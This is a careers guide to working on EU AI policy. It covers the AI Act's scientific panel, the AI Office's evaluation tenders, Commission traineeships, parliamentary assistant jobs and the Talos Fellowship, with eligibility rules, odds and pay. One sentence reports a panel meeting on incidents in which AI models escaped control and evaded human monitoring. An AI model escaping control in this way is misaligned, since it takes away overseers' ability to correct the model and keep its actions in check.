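In June 2025, the European Commission announced that it was seeking members for the AI Scientific Panel (*Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel*, 2025), and on 1 June 2026 it announced the appointment of 60 members (*AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). Members serve in a personal capacity for two years, and the Commission can renew their terms.

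The Commission selected members of the scientific panel for expertise in areas such as evaluating capabilities, cyberattacks, the security of AI companies and measuring computing power. At least 80% of the members must come from the EU, EFTA or the European Economic Area, and no country can have more than three, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. When candidates were equally qualified, the Commission preferred those of the under-represented gender.

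The European Commission lists 60 panel members. Of these, 47 are from the EU, with at least one from each member state, and three are from EFTA countries. The other ten include Yoshua Bengio of Canada, Miles Brundage of the United States, and two Britons, Jacob Hilton and Adam Gleave. The panel is one of the few parts of the EU system that British and American safety researchers can join without EU citizenship.

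People who work in Britain can also serve on the panel. Its members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an Irish professor at Cambridge, as chair, and Nicolas Moës, a Belgian who has led The Future Society, as vice-chair. The University of Cambridge lists two more of its academics as members, Lorenzo Pacchiardi and José Hernández-Orallo.

Panel members may not work for or have a contract with a provider of general-purpose models during their term, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*. The rule excludes researchers at Anthropic or Google DeepMind, but not people who do paid work for the Commission. Gleave, for instance, runs FAR.AI, a research nonprofit that tests models for the AI Office under contract. The Commission publishes members' declarations of interest.

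Panel membership is not a salaried job, but the Commission pays members who take on a specific task as rapporteur or contributor. Members can still have real influence. The panel can alert the AI Office to systemic risks and, if at least a third of its members agree, ask the Office to demand information from a company, though the Office may refuse. On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting on incidents in which models had escaped control, whether people can still monitor what models are doing, and AI systems that improve themselves.

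Most members work in academia, and many are well known in their field, so the panel is not an entry route for beginners. The current terms run until mid-2028. If the Commission again takes a year to choose members, it may invite applications in 2027.

### Contracts for testing models

The AI Office also pays outside organisations for technical work. The European Commission's tender notice *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) invited bids for six lots, worth €9.08 million in total according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. Five lots each cover one kind of risk: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, sociotechnical risks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The sixth is for software and cloud support to test AI agents on complex tasks.

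For each risk, the contractor holds workshops with the AI Office to work out how a model could cause harm and at what point the danger becomes unacceptable. It then builds new evaluations that only the Commission can use, and adapts existing public ones to the same framework. The Office can also order red-teaming or studies of "uplift", meaning how much a model helps someone do something dangerous. Unit A.3 recruits technology specialists to do much the same work.

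FAR.AI is leading the three-year project on CBRN weapons, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (FAR.AI Staff, 2026). Its partners are SecureBio, which studies biological threats, and SaferAI, which models AI risks. The subcontractors are GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp. FAR.AI is also a subcontractor for red-teaming on the manipulation lot. The consultancy Technopolis Group won the work on sociotechnical risks, which runs until the end of 2028. Its collaborators include the Dutch research organisation TNO and academics from Leiden and Oxford. EU procurement rules require the Commission to publish the results of large tenders, so people who want to work on loss of control can look up that lot's contractor on the EU's tenders website.

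The Staff Regulations don't require the contractors' employees to be EU citizens, and they don't take EPSO tests. But they have no say in whether the Commission acts on their findings, and they can't publish evaluations that the Commission keeps private, which is a drawback for researchers who need publications. Funding is also limited. If the lots were equal, each would get about €500,000 a year over three years, enough for perhaps four or five researchers, and six organisations share the CBRN lot.

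## Commission traineeships

The Blue Book traineeship is the Commission's paid five-month placement, mainly for graduates. Applicants take no EPSO test and need no work experience, so it is the easiest way for a young EU citizen to start working inside the Commission. It does not lead directly to a job, and the AI Office appears never to have taken a Blue Book trainee. The main benefit is meeting people, because managers fill many temporary jobs without advertising them publicly.

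### Who can apply, and when

Sessions run from 1 March to 31 July and from 1 October to the end of February. Applications for the March 2027 session closed on 4 September 2026. The next application period, for the October session, runs from 15 February to 12 March 2027, according to the European Commission's *Calendar*.

The European Commission (2026) adopted new rules in July that apply from the March 2027 session. University graduates must have completed a degree course of at least three years before applications close, so final-year students have to wait. Graduates need English, French or German at level C1, and EU citizens also need a second official EU language at B2. There is no upper age limit. The European Commission's *Eligibility criteria* explains that a British degree counts if the course lasted three years, whereas the AI Office's 2026 call for contract staff required British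 degrees to be formally recognised.

The Commission rejects applicants for its Blue Book traineeship who have already spent more than six weeks working in an EU institution, body or agency, even unpaid or part-time. Internships with members of the European Parliament count towards the six weeks. Someone who wants to do the traineeship and also work as a parliamentary assistant therefore has to do the traineeship first.

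### Scoring and preselection

The first application is a long form about education, languages and experience, with all the evidence in a single PDF. Candidates send no CV, references or motivation letter at this stage. Mojca Boltin, the head of the Traineeships Office, explained in a webinar for vocational schools that a computer scores the forms against fixed criteria, without using AI. The Commission applies national guiding rates to EU candidates, so they compete mainly with people from their own country. A three-member committee then checks the documents of the highest scorers.

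In selection for the new vocational strand, education counts for 45%, languages and work experience for 20% each, skills in high demand for 10% and other criteria for 5%, according to EfVET's *European Commission opens Blue Book traineeships to VET graduates*. For university graduates, the Commission names the criteria but doesn't appear to publish the weights. Informal accounts from 2023 put education at about half the points and suggested a bonus for less common fields such as science and engineering. If there is still such a bonus, a machine learning graduate has an advantage, since most trainees studied politics, law or economics.

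Applicants with good scores can still be rejected for careless paperwork. *Getting into the European Commission through the Blue Book* (2026), an August guide by two successful applicants, warns that the Commission rejects applications whose dates don't match the documents. Candidates also have to provide proof of every language they claim except their mother tongue, which earns no points. Someone who grew up with both German and Italian should therefore declare one as a mother tongue and get a certificate for the other.

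### The odds

The Commission receives around 36,000 applications a year for nearly 2,000 places, according to the European Commission's *Commission updates its flagship Blue Book traineeship* (2026). That is an average success rate of about 5.5%. The August guide gives much better odds for a recent session, with 941 places for about 10,000 applicants, but it cites no source for the number of applicants.

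The guide's number may leave out applicants from outside the EU, who compete for very few places. They made up about a third of all applicants in 2022, according to figures in the European Commission's *Blue Book Traineeships General* (2023). If the share is still a third, an EU citizen's chance is about 8%.

Applicants' chances vary widely by nationality. Between 2019 and 2022, about 6% of Italian applicants got a place, compared with 12% of Germans and Irish and over 30% of Estonians, although only about 20 Estonians applied per session.

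### How a unit picks a trainee

Candidates who pass the document check enter a database called the Virtual Blue Book, which holds about three people for every place. They can see all the available positions before applications open. They can then apply for one position in each of three rounds. According to the European Commission's *Phase 1*, candidates write a cover letter for each position and a general statement of up to 1,500 characters, roughly 250 words.

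The preselection score no longer affects the outcome. Each unit chooses its own trainee, often after a short, informal interview that may come without warning. It can choose at any time and doesn't have to notify unsuccessful candidates. An official's promise on the phone isn't binding, so it is safer for candidates to keep applying until the Traineeships Office sends a written offer. Anyone who declines that offer is excluded from that session.

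Many positions attract few applications, even though there are three candidates per place. The guide's figures, taken from the application portal over several sessions, show that the median position had one or two applications after the first round and three or four after the third. Many people in the database evidently don't use all their applications. The president's private office, by contrast, gets almost 50 applications for a position.

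The guide recommends sending a short email to the head of any interesting unit before the first round, describing relevant skills and asking whether an application would be welcome. It also suggests waiting until the last day of each round to see how many people have applied. In the third round, the safest choice is a position for which the candidate is well qualified and few others have applied.

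Units that still have no trainee after three rounds can pick anyone left in the database, including people who never applied to them. At that point candidates get a message saying they were unsuccessful, which the guide calls premature. Writing to units with unfilled positions can still lead to a traineeship.

### Getting close to the AI Office

DG CONNECT offers 20 to 26 positions per session, about one in forty of all Commission traineeships. According to the guide, none has been in the AI Office. The two former applicants don't explain how they know this, but they had compiled the positions on offer in several sessions. The rules don't bar the AI Office from taking trainees. The Traineeships Office decides how many places each department gets, and DG CONNECT could give one to unit A.2 or A.3.

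A candidate can write to those two units early and ask whether they expect to have a trainee. If neither does, the DG CONNECT units that enforce the EU's rules on online platforms are probably the best substitute. A trainee there would see how the Commission demands documents from large technology companies and builds a case, which is close to what A.2 does. They could also easily meet people from the AI Office.

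Technical candidates can also consider DIGIT, the Commission's IT department, and the Joint Research Centre. DIGIT has 8 to 10 positions per session. The Joint Research Centre has about as many, all outside Brussels, and also runs its own scientific traineeships, which may suit a researcher better than an administrative placement. Executive agencies are a poor choice for anyone who hopes to stay, because their heads of unit cannot put trainees forward for the CAST test.

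### British and other non-EU applicants

According to the guide, all non-EU nationals have shared a quota of just over 40 places per session, or 4% to 5% of the total. A little more than 1% of the non-EU nationals who applied between 2019 and 2022 got a place.

The July 2026 rules make this harder for Britons. Nationals of countries preparing to join the EU, such as Albania, are now eligible in the same way as EU citizens, though departments can still refuse them. Departments can take trainees from any other non-EU country only in "exceptional and duly justified circumstances" and with prior agreement from the human resources department. The Commission still advertises a limited number of non-EU places, so it may be generous with these exceptions. The first selection under the new rules is under way.

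The guide lists DIGIT and the European Data Protection Supervisor as open to non-EU nationals, but not DG CONNECT. Non-EU candidates also can't be chosen in the late selection after the third round. A Briton who got a place would still need EU citizenship for almost any job in the institutions afterwards, so the experience is more useful to someone who plans to work for a think tank or a company.

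### The grant

The grant is a quarter of a new AD5 official's basic salary. The European Commission's *Programme essentials* puts it at €1,538.16 a month. For March 2027, the Czech Foreign Ministry's *Blue Book 2027* (2026) gives €1,572 for trainees in Luxembourg. The amount should be the same in Brussels, because the rules adjust the grant only for trainees elsewhere. If the budget allows, trainees also get a one-off travel payment, which the ministry puts at €275, and up to 5% of the grant for meals and public transport.

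A room in Brussels costs €750 to €1,000 a month, by the guide's estimate. That leaves a trainee about €570 to €820 for everything else, which is enough for a recent graduate without dependants but not for someone with a mortgage.

### What happens after five months

The traineeship ends on a fixed date. The Commission lets only a handful of trainees stay longer, for up to three months, to help the next group settle in. The European Commission's *Frequently asked questions* refers people who ask about careers to EPSO's website.

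In a comment under *More EAs should consider working for the EU*, current and former Commission staff guess that 10–20% of trainees stay on and, with low confidence, that more than 70% of Commission staff under 30 started as Blue Book trainees. The two guesses are compatible because there are nearly 2,000 trainees a year, so even 10% would supply almost 200 young recruits. But colleagues who were once trainees themselves give a misleading picture of the odds, because the trainees who had to leave aren't there to describe their experience.

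The Commission doesn't appear to publish figures on how many trainees stay on. In *Application statistics for Blue Book Traineeship, 2020-2025*, Mee (2025) asked it for data on applicants and placements in each unit, but not on how many trainees got jobs. The Traineeships Office sent nine attachments in reply.

If an EU citizen has an 8% chance of getting a traineeship and then a 10–20% chance of staying on afterwards, the combined chance is about 0.8–1.6%. That ranges from about the same as to nearly twice the average applicant's chance of reaching the graduate competition's reserve list, but the traineeship usually leads only to a temporary contract.

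### Why managers hire former trainees

According to the same insiders, most temporary jobs are never advertised publicly unless they are part of a large recruitment drive. When someone goes on parental leave, their unit may have money for a replacement but little time to look for one. The head of unit can ask colleagues to recommend someone, or hire a trainee who already knows the files and has shown that they can write a usable briefing.

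Some departments also put their trainees forward for the CAST test, and those who pass can be hired when a contract post opens anywhere in the Commission. Other trainees first stay on as interim staff, paid by an employment agency to cover a staffing gap.

Luck matters too, since even an admired trainee can't stay if the unit has no budget. The insiders say people with a technical, legal or economic background find it easier to stay than the many trainees who studied politics. Trainees can improve their chances by asking for the CAST test in their first weeks. It also helps to have coffee with people in other units, including junior staff, who can often best explain how they got their contracts.

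Contacts probably matter less for technical jobs at the AI Office than for jobs elsewhere in the Commission, because the Office has advertised most of its technical jobs publicly. They could matter more for governance specialists, because the 2026 call had no policy officer profile.

### The Junior Professionals Programme

The Junior Professionals Programme offers two years in the Commission, with three placements. Blue Book trainees can apply from about a month into their traineeship, and contract agents can apply too. In 2023 the programme took 25 people from around 1,000 applicants.

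Applicants first take a multiple-choice exam, which about half passed at that time. Each department then chooses which trainees to send to the final interview, where candidates give a presentation on an EU policy area they draw at random.

The Commission normally employs participants as temporary agents, so they can enter internal competitions for permanent posts, though they still have to pass one. The programme is best for people who want a general Commission career, since someone who wants to evaluate AI models could be rotated into farm policy or budget work.

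Applicants must have less than three years' work experience after their bachelor's degree. This limit conflicts somewhat with the advice on when to do the traineeship.

### When the traineeship is worth it

The insiders recommend doing the traineeship after one or two years of work rather than straight after graduation, because managers prefer to offer contracts to people who already have skills. A graduate who starts work in September 2026 and begins the traineeship in October 2027 would have some skills to offer and still be well within the Junior Professionals Programme's limit on work experience. With two and a half years' experience, the same person would have to apply to the programme at the first opportunity.

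A commenter under the post objected that the traineeship is unattractive for people with more experience, because they can't be sure which unit they will join and have perhaps a 10% chance of staying. The insiders replied that it is often the only way to get in and hear about later openings.

The commenter is right about experienced AI specialists. A model evaluator with five years' experience would give up a salary for a total of about €7,900, probably not work in the AI Office, and still have to go through CAST to get a contract. They would also have to give the Commission 30 days' notice before publishing anything related to its work. They can apply directly for the AI Office's contract posts, and lose little by waiting for the next call. The traineeship makes much more sense for a recent law or computer science graduate who has no comparable offer and wants to find out whether the Commission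 suits them.

### Traineeships in Parliament and the Council

Parliament and the Council run their own traineeships. The latest application period for Parliament's Schuman traineeship ended on 31 October 2026. Their trainees tend to be further from policy decisions than those in the Commission, because members of Parliament and national governments make most of the decisions.

Parliament's political groups also take trainees and set their own conditions. The Socialists and Democrats, for example, accept trainees only up to the age of 35 and expect them to share the group's values, according to the S&D Group's *General conditions governing eligibility and admission*. The group normally requires EU citizenship. Spending more than six weeks in any of these schemes rules out a later Blue Book traineeship.

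## Parliamentary assistant and political group jobs

Members of the European Parliament choose their own assistants, who do not have to take an EPSO test. A member can decide to hire someone after a single conversation. The political groups also recruit their own staff. These jobs are probably the fastest way for a governance specialist to start working on AI legislation, but they can also end quickly.

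| Job | Who chooses | Contract | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accredited assistant | One or more members | EU contract under Title VII of the CEOS | The end of the term, the member's departure or a loss of trust |
| Local assistant | A member | National contract in the member's home country | National law decides, but the money stops with the mandate |
| Group adviser | A political group | EU contract, usually as a temporary agent | The group's decision, for example after losing seats |
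| Committee administrator | Parliament's secretariat, mainly from competition lists | Permanent official | Retirement or resignation, in most cases |

### How a member hires

Every member gets the same monthly staff budget. The European Parliament's *Decisión de la Mesa del Parlamento Europeo* (2025) set it at €32,072 from 1 July 2025. Each December, Parliament normally adjusts the amount in line with EU salaries and backdates the change to July. In *US Flash July 2026* (2026), the staff union Union Syndicale expected those salaries to rise by more than 3% this year, which would take the budget to over €33,000.

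Members never receive the money for their staff themselves and may not employ close relatives, according to the European Parliament's *MEP staff*. Otherwise they can hire whomever they like, within limits on numbers and spending. A member can have up to four accredited and ten local assistants at a time, plus a fifth accredited one for up to a month during a handover (European Parliament, 2024). At least 40% of the budget is reserved for accredited assistants. By the European Parliament's count, about 2,000 accredited assistants work for the 720 members, an average of just under three each.

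### Accredited and local assistants

Accredited assistants have a contract with Parliament and work on its premises in Brussels, Strasbourg or Luxembourg. Local assistants have a contract with the member and work in the country that elected the member. Most members employ both and have local staff handle constituency work, according to LSE's *How do local staff contribute to the representation of citizens in* (2023). An accredited post is therefore the better fit for someone who wants to negotiate AI law.

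The local jobs have one advantage for British applicants, because the citizenship condition in Article 128 of the CEOS covers only accredited assistants, while national law governs local contracts. Britons can live and work in Ireland without a visa, so an Irish member could in principle hire a British assistant in Dublin. The assistant could research AI policy there and travel occasionally to Brussels at the member's request, but would be far from most of the negotiations.

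Accredited assistants have their own pay scale of 19 grades. Basic monthly salaries run from €2,377 to €10,949 before tax, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *2025 Annual Update of the Remuneration and Pensions of the Officials* (2025). People who move to Belgium for the job can also get an expatriation allowance of at least €514. The member proposes the grade, taking into account the candidate's qualifications, experience and duties. The top six grades require a degree or equivalent experience.

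The member's budget constrains an assistant's pay more than the salary scale does. One assistant at the highest grade would use over a third of the budget. A member who spends 60% of it on accredited staff has about €19,240 a month for them. That would cover an average of €6,410 each for three assistants, roughly grade 12, or €4,810 each for four, just below grade 9. Allowances come out of the same money, so actual salaries would be lower. Candidates would benefit from asking how many people the member plans to employ before they discuss a grade.

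Parliament caps local assistants' monthly pay at three and a half times the average full-time wage in the member's country. If that average is €3,000, the cap is €10,500. Assistants who mainly do secretarial work can receive at most 60% of the cap.

### Why the job can end suddenly

If an accredited assistant works for only one member, the contract ends when that member resigns, dies or leaves to become a minister. Working for several members gives some protection. For example, Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green who worked on the AI Act, shares an accredited assistant with three other members, according to the European Parliament's public list of assistants.

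Parliament can also end the contract early, with one to three months' notice, if the member no longer trusts the assistant, which is much easier to establish than misconduct. In a 2017 decision quoted in a court judgment on BAILII, Parliament told an assistant that trust had broken down mainly because of "communication difficulties with the colleagues" and her failure to accept authority.

Assistants can challenge a dismissal in court, but a ruling can take years, and they will usually need another job before then. The General Court (2026) ruled in June on a dismissal for loss of trust in a case registered in 2023. Unemployed assistants who meet the conditions can receive an EU allowance of €1,248 to €2,937 a month.

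### What an assistant does on an AI law

When Parliament starts work on a proposed law, one member leads as rapporteur, and the other political groups appoint shadow rapporteurs to negotiate for them. Two committees led jointly on the AI Act, so it had two rapporteurs. An assistant to any of these members first explains the proposal to the member and finds out what the member wants to change. The assistant then drafts amendments, meets companies and campaigners, and looks for support in other offices.

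Members tabled more than 3,000 amendments to the AI Act, too many to negotiate one by one. Assistants and group advisers met to combine them into compromise texts and left the most political disputes to their members. In the talks with the Council and the Commission, known as trilogues, staff from the three institutions likewise went through the text line by line between the political meetings. Staff are the first to face questions such as how much computing power should make a model subject to stricter rules, which few members can answer without help.

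The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no specific duties for makers of general-purpose models. Parliament and the Council added them during the negotiations, so the AI Office's most important powers over frontier companies come from the stage at which assistants have the most influence.

Kai Zenner is the best-documented example. He worked in the Brussels office of the Konrad Adenauer Foundation, which is close to Germany's Christian Democrats, and in mid-2017 became head of office to Axel Voss, an MEP from that party, according to Table.Media's *Kai Zenner*. Voss was a shadow rapporteur on the AI Act, and Zenner took part in the negotiations "on a technical level", according to Tech Policy Press' *Kai Zenner*. In 2023 Zenner won an award for best assistant in Parliament, and Politico ranked him 13th among the most influential people in Brussels. He also joined AI expert groups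 at the OECD and the United Nations.

These profiles show how prominent an assistant can become, but they do not identify any clause of the Act that Zenner wrote or changed. Zenner's long stay is also unusual, and was possible only because voters re-elected Voss in 2019 and 2024. Besides AI, the key files he lists in *The AI Act and the EU's digital competitiveness* include data protection, whistleblowers and Eurojust, the EU's agency for judicial cooperation. Someone who joins a member's office to work on frontier models should expect a similar mix, and may also have to handle the member's diary and travel, which The Parliament Magazine's *The Parliament APA FAQ's Guide is available to read now* includes among an assistant's typical tasks.

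Laura Caroli worked on the Act for Brando Benifei, one of its two rapporteurs, and later joined the Washington think tank CSIS. Neither Caroli nor Zenner came from an AI safety organisation, and public examples of assistants who did are hard to find. A safety researcher who wants such a job will probably have to explain to the member why AI safety matters, as well as why they are the right person for the job.

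Since the three institutions agreed on the AI omnibus in May 2026, Parliament has had less AI legislation to negotiate and more enforcement to scrutinise. Assistants draft written questions to the Commission and prepare members for hearings. They can also work on the EU budget, which Parliament adopts with the Council. The AI Office still needs money for the about 40 contract jobs it advertised in July, so an assistant to a member of the budgets committee might do more for AI safety than one who writes speeches about the AI Act.

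### Political groups and committee secretariats

Political groups employ advisers who usually follow one committee for all the group's members. They brief the group's negotiators, help them agree on a common position and prepare voting lists. An adviser on the internal market committee may influence how dozens of members vote on AI, while an assistant mainly influences one member. Advisers tend to have more experience than assistants, and former assistants are natural candidates for adviser jobs because the group already knows them.

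The groups advertise vacancies on their own websites, according to EPSO's *How to apply for other staff categories*. For instance, EPP Group's *Parliamentary Work Assistant* (2026) invited applications until 15 September for a support job in Brussels, a contract agent post in function group II, well below adviser level. Advisers are usually temporary agents on the AD scale, where the basic salary starts at €6,153 a month. They do not lose their jobs when a single member leaves, but a group that loses many seats also loses part of its staff budget.

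Committee secretariats are politically neutral. Their administrators organise meetings and hearings, advise on procedure and help rapporteurs from any party prepare texts. Most are officials, who have passed a competition run by EPSO or by Parliament itself. Parliament has held its own competition at AD6 and treats the resulting list in the same way as EPSO's. A candidate who reaches the list in EPSO's current graduate or AI competition could therefore ask the relevant secretariat about vacancies.

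*More EAs should consider working for the EU* argues that people in Parliament generally have the most impact in political jobs, either with a member or with a group. It is based on much better knowledge of the Commission than of Parliament, but the claim makes sense, because a neutral administrator cannot openly argue for stricter safety rules. A commenter with experience of the institutions also found committee secretariats very interesting for people who end up in the right committee. Secretariat jobs suit someone who would like to follow AI policy for decades, working for members from every party.

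### Finding an opening

Four committees deal with most AI questions. The internal market and civil liberties committees handled the AI Act and the omnibus, the industry committee covers research and computing infrastructure, and the legal affairs committee covers liability and copyright. The members to approach first are those who have led Parliament's work on AI. Besides Voss, Benifei and van Sparrentak, they include Arba Kokalari of Sweden and Michael McNamara of Ireland, the rapporteurs on the omnibus.

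Parliament publishes the names of members' assistants, so candidates can ask them about vacancies. Assistants often know that a colleague is leaving before the member advertises, if the member advertises at all. A traineeship in a member's office is another common way to hear about jobs and prove oneself.

Most vacancies come up after European elections, when new members need a whole team within weeks and assistants of defeated members are looking for work. The next election is in June 2029. In January 2027, Parliament will elect its president and vice-presidents and renew its committees. Some members will then work on AI for the first time and may need an assistant who understands it.

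Political sympathy matters more for these jobs than on any other route into the institutions. Maynooth University's *Tips on Applying to be a Parliamentary Assistant* advises candidates to decide which party or group they want to work with before looking at individual members, and then to write a personal letter that matches the member's interests. Few members require every assistant to belong to a party, but all need someone who can defend their positions in a negotiation. A candidate who wants strict rules for AI companies would be unhappy drafting amendments to weaken those rules.

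Negotiations are mostly in English, but many members also want an assistant who speaks their own language, since voters and journalists at home write to the office in it. A Polish AI lawyer therefore has a better chance with a Polish member than with a French one, unless the Polish member's office already has enough native speakers. Small countries have few members, so a Maltese or Estonian candidate may have to look mainly for offices that work in English.

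### Speed against security

An MEP can choose an assistant in days, and the paperwork usually takes weeks, whereas a candidate for the AI Office's latest contract posts may wait more than a year between applying and starting. Some people become assistants within a few years of graduating, and they may then negotiate with officials twenty years older. An assistant who does well can quickly become widely known among people who work on AI in Brussels.

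Parliamentary assistants depend on one member of the European Parliament for their work, grade and reference. This is especially dangerous for an assistant who discovers wrongdoing. Agence Europe's *General Court of European Union rules against Parliament for failing to protect* describes an assistant who had reported harassment and financial irregularities involving a member. Parliament moved the assistant to another member, later relieved them of their duties and did not renew their contract. The court ruled in September 2024 that Parliament had not protected the assistant properly. If Parliament's president finds a member guilty of harassing an assistant, Parliament now deducts the assistant's pay from the member's budget and bars the member from using the assistant's services.

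Accredited assistants also have no set career path within Parliament, and to get a permanent post they must pass a competition, usually an open one. Political group advisers can enter certain internal competitions after ten years' service, but years spent as an accredited assistant do not count towards the ten.

Party affiliation is probably a smaller problem than many applicants fear. The Staff Regulations (*Regulation No 31 (EEC), 11 (EAEC)*, published by Sdu) prohibit discrimination based on political opinion and do not allow an official's personal file to mention political activities. Affiliation also cannot affect a candidate's score on EPSO's multiple-choice tests. It matters more for jobs that depend on personal trust, such as working for a member from a rival group or for a think tank that wants to be on good terms with every group. Experience with a mainstream group is unremarkable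 in Brussels, but a candidate who spent two years with a party that wants to abolish the Commission may find that difficult to explain in a Commission interview.

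## Fellowships that train people for EU AI policy

A fellowship in AI policy usually combines a course, introductions to people in the field and a few months of paid work. The main one for EU policy is the Talos Fellowship, which the nonprofit Talos Network runs twice a year. Most of its placements are at think tanks. Fellows get no legal advantage when applying to the institutions. For example, a fellow who wants a contract job testing models at the AI Office must still register in CAST and pass the exam.

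### From Training for Good to Talos

Training for Good, a charity from the effective altruism movement, started the programme in 2022 as the EU Tech Policy Fellowship. The first call, *Announcing the EU Tech Policy Fellowship*, was open only to EU citizens. Participants studied AI governance online for six weeks, spent a week in Brussels and then followed one of two tracks. Some worked for about three months at an organisation such as the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank. Others got a month's stipend to apply for jobs at the Commission or in party politics, along with interview training, application feedback and a mentor. Most stipends were between €1,250 and €1,750 a month.

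For the 2023 edition, Training for Good raised the usual stipend to between €1,750 and €2,250, lengthened the placements to about five months and added a second week in Brussels. About 30 people had taken part by the end of that year, when Training for Good announced that the fellowship would move to a new organisation and take two cohorts a year. The new organisation is named after Talos, the bronze automaton that protects Europa in Greek myth.

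The track for job applicants ended with the move. Fellows now do either the training alone or the training and a placement. They still get career coaching, but the old track was the part of the programme aimed most directly at jobs in the institutions. A month's stipend was probably never enough for the track to work well, because the Commission takes so long to hire.

### What fellows do

Talos Network's call for its spring 2026 cohort describes eight weeks of online study, from late January to mid-March. Fellows do weekly readings, hear from guest speakers and write a policy brief, which Talos publishes. The topics include the risks of advanced AI, regulatory approaches in the EU, the United States and China, the EU's other digital laws, and export controls. Someone who already works on the AI Act will know much of this, so the course is more useful to machine learning graduates who have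 never read an EU regulation, or to lawyers who haven't thought about what a frontier model might do.

Fellows then spend a week in Brussels at a summit with workshops and networking events. At the spring 2025 cohort's summit, speakers came from the AI Office, DG CONNECT and campaign groups, and fellows practised pitching a policy (Mason-Williams, 2025, *Israel Mason-Williams*). Talos pays for travel and accommodation. This may be the most valuable week of the programme for people who want to work in the institutions, because they can ask officials which units are hiring and what the work is like, and may later hear from them about unadvertised jobs.

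Placements last four to six months. According to *Applications for the EU Tech Policy Fellowship*, fellows on a placement received €2,000 a month in 2024, which is more than the Commission pays its Blue Book trainees. Talos now budgets €20,000 for a six-month placement, or about €3,300 a month, but that may include taxes and other costs as well as pay.

### Getting in

Applicants for the spring 2026 Talos cohort first filled in a form with short essay questions. Shortlisted applicants did a 90-minute test task and a 30-minute automated interview, and then had a live interview with Talos staff. Host organisations might also interview candidates for a placement. Candidates whom no host chose could still do the training.

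Mason-Williams writes that Talos chose 20 fellows from "thousands of applicants" for spring 2025. Talos doesn't appear to have published its own figure. If there were at least 2,000 applicants, no more than 1% got in, which is close to the average odds in EPSO's graduate competition. As with EPSO, the average is a poor guide to a serious candidate's chances, since Talos's first form takes less than an hour. The programme has since grown to about 50 fellows a year.

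Applicants need an undergraduate degree, and many fellows have a master's or a doctorate. Talos no longer requires EU citizenship but has a "strong preference" for it, because many of the most important jobs in the institutions are open only to EU citizens. A British applicant can get in, but has to be strong enough to make up for being ineligible for those jobs, which the fellowship is partly meant to lead to.

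The application process is slow, but not compared with the Commission's. People who applied in October 2025 heard back in December, started studying in January and could begin a placement in April. Past calls closed in April for the summer cohort and in October for the spring cohort.

### Where the placements are

In a fundraising post from late 2025, Talos Network names 13 organisations that take fellows. They include CEPS, the Centre for Future Generations, the Future of Life Institute, The Future Society, SaferAI and OECD.AI, the AI policy arm of an intergovernmental organisation. None of the 13 is an EU institution or a national ministry. Talos also mentions placements in governments, but asks for money to make more of them possible. In an earlier appeal, *Talos Network needs your support in 2025*, Conrad said Talos hoped to launch placements in EU institutions.

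Fellows at think tanks mostly do research and writing. For example, the Centre for Future Generations' *Welcoming the October 2025 intake of Talos Fellows* introduces three fellows. One would develop scenarios of how AI might progress, another would work on policy research and outreach, and the third, who had a machine learning background, would study how AI safety relates to EU policy. Talos pays for the six-month placements.

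This is good preparation for more think tank work and probably for a job with a member of Parliament, who needs someone to explain the issues and draft amendments. It was less suited to the AI Office's July 2026 call, which had no profile for policy officers. A fellow with a politics degree and six months of writing policy papers would have struggled to qualify for any job in that call except perhaps one in operations.

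Talos can't easily solve this by paying for placements inside the Commission, because under the secondment rules the Commission could take employees of nonprofits like Talos only by exception. A member of Parliament or a national ministry is a more realistic host. A ministry placement could lead to a secondment, but only if the ministry then hired the fellow.

### What 58 out of 83 means

Talos reports that 58 of its 83 alumni from 2022 to 2025, or 70%, moved into roles "directly contributing to advanced AI policy and safety". It doesn't define these roles or say how long people stayed in them. The employers it names include the European Commission, UK AISI, the OECD, CEPS, RAND Europe, national parliaments and more than a dozen think tanks, so the 70% is not limited to jobs in the EU institutions.

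Neither Talos nor Conrad says how many of the 58 went to EU institutions, though Talos mentions the AI Office in almost everything it publishes about its alumni, and Conrad wrote that "many" alumni had impactful roles there or at Brussels think tanks. The share is probably well below half, because the placements are mostly at think tanks and, according to Conrad, many of them turn into permanent jobs with the host. Talos lists its alumni online, and an applicant who wants to join the AI Office would learn more by writing to two alumni who work there than from the 70% figure.

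It is also unclear which alumni the percentage covers. The fundraising post describes an alumni network of more than 100 people but bases the percentage on 83. It may leave out the latest cohort, which would be fair because they had not had time to find jobs. If they should be counted and none of them had a relevant role, the share would fall below 60%. In a 2026 job advertisement, Talos Network reports 130 alumni since 2022 and says that over 70% of fellows have moved into relevant roles. If that percentage covers all 130, at least 91 people have moved into such roles, 33 more than in the earlier count. The newer fellows may have done just as well, or Talos may have applied the old percentage to a larger group.

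It must sometimes be unclear whether a fellow has moved into a new role. Mason-Williams was a doctoral student before the fellowship and remained one afterwards. He then wrote a paper on how unreliable AI research can mislead policymakers, presented it at a workshop at a major machine learning conference, and began organising events for Talos alumni in London. This work contributes to AI governance, but whether it counts as a transition depends on a definition that Talos hasn't published.

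Even so, 70% is a good result for people at the start of their careers, and higher than Talos was aiming for. Conrad's targets for 2030 were more than 400 graduates and more than 200 people moved into AI policy careers, or about half.

### Whether they would have got there anyway

A programme that picks 20 people out of thousands is likely to have a high success rate. Applicants who get through a test task and two interviews on AI policy are already talented and keen to work in the field. The 70% figure includes some people who would have found an AI policy job without Talos.

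The best comparison would be with applicants who reached the final interview and just missed out. Talos must have their names and could look up what they are doing now. Suppose, as a made-up example, that 40% of them had also ended up in AI policy. The fellowship would then have made the difference for about 30% of fellows, or 25 of the 83. With a 2026 budget of €2.5 million and about 50 fellows a year, Talos would be spending around €170,000 for each additional person in the field. The budget also pays for other programmes, so the true cost could be much lower. A donor can't tell from the 70% figure alone whether the cost is €70,000 or €500,000.

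When Training for Good spun off the fellowship, it said it had commissioned an external evaluation and expected to publish the results in early 2024. Those results don't appear to be public. They would cover only the first 30 or so fellows, but might well address this problem.

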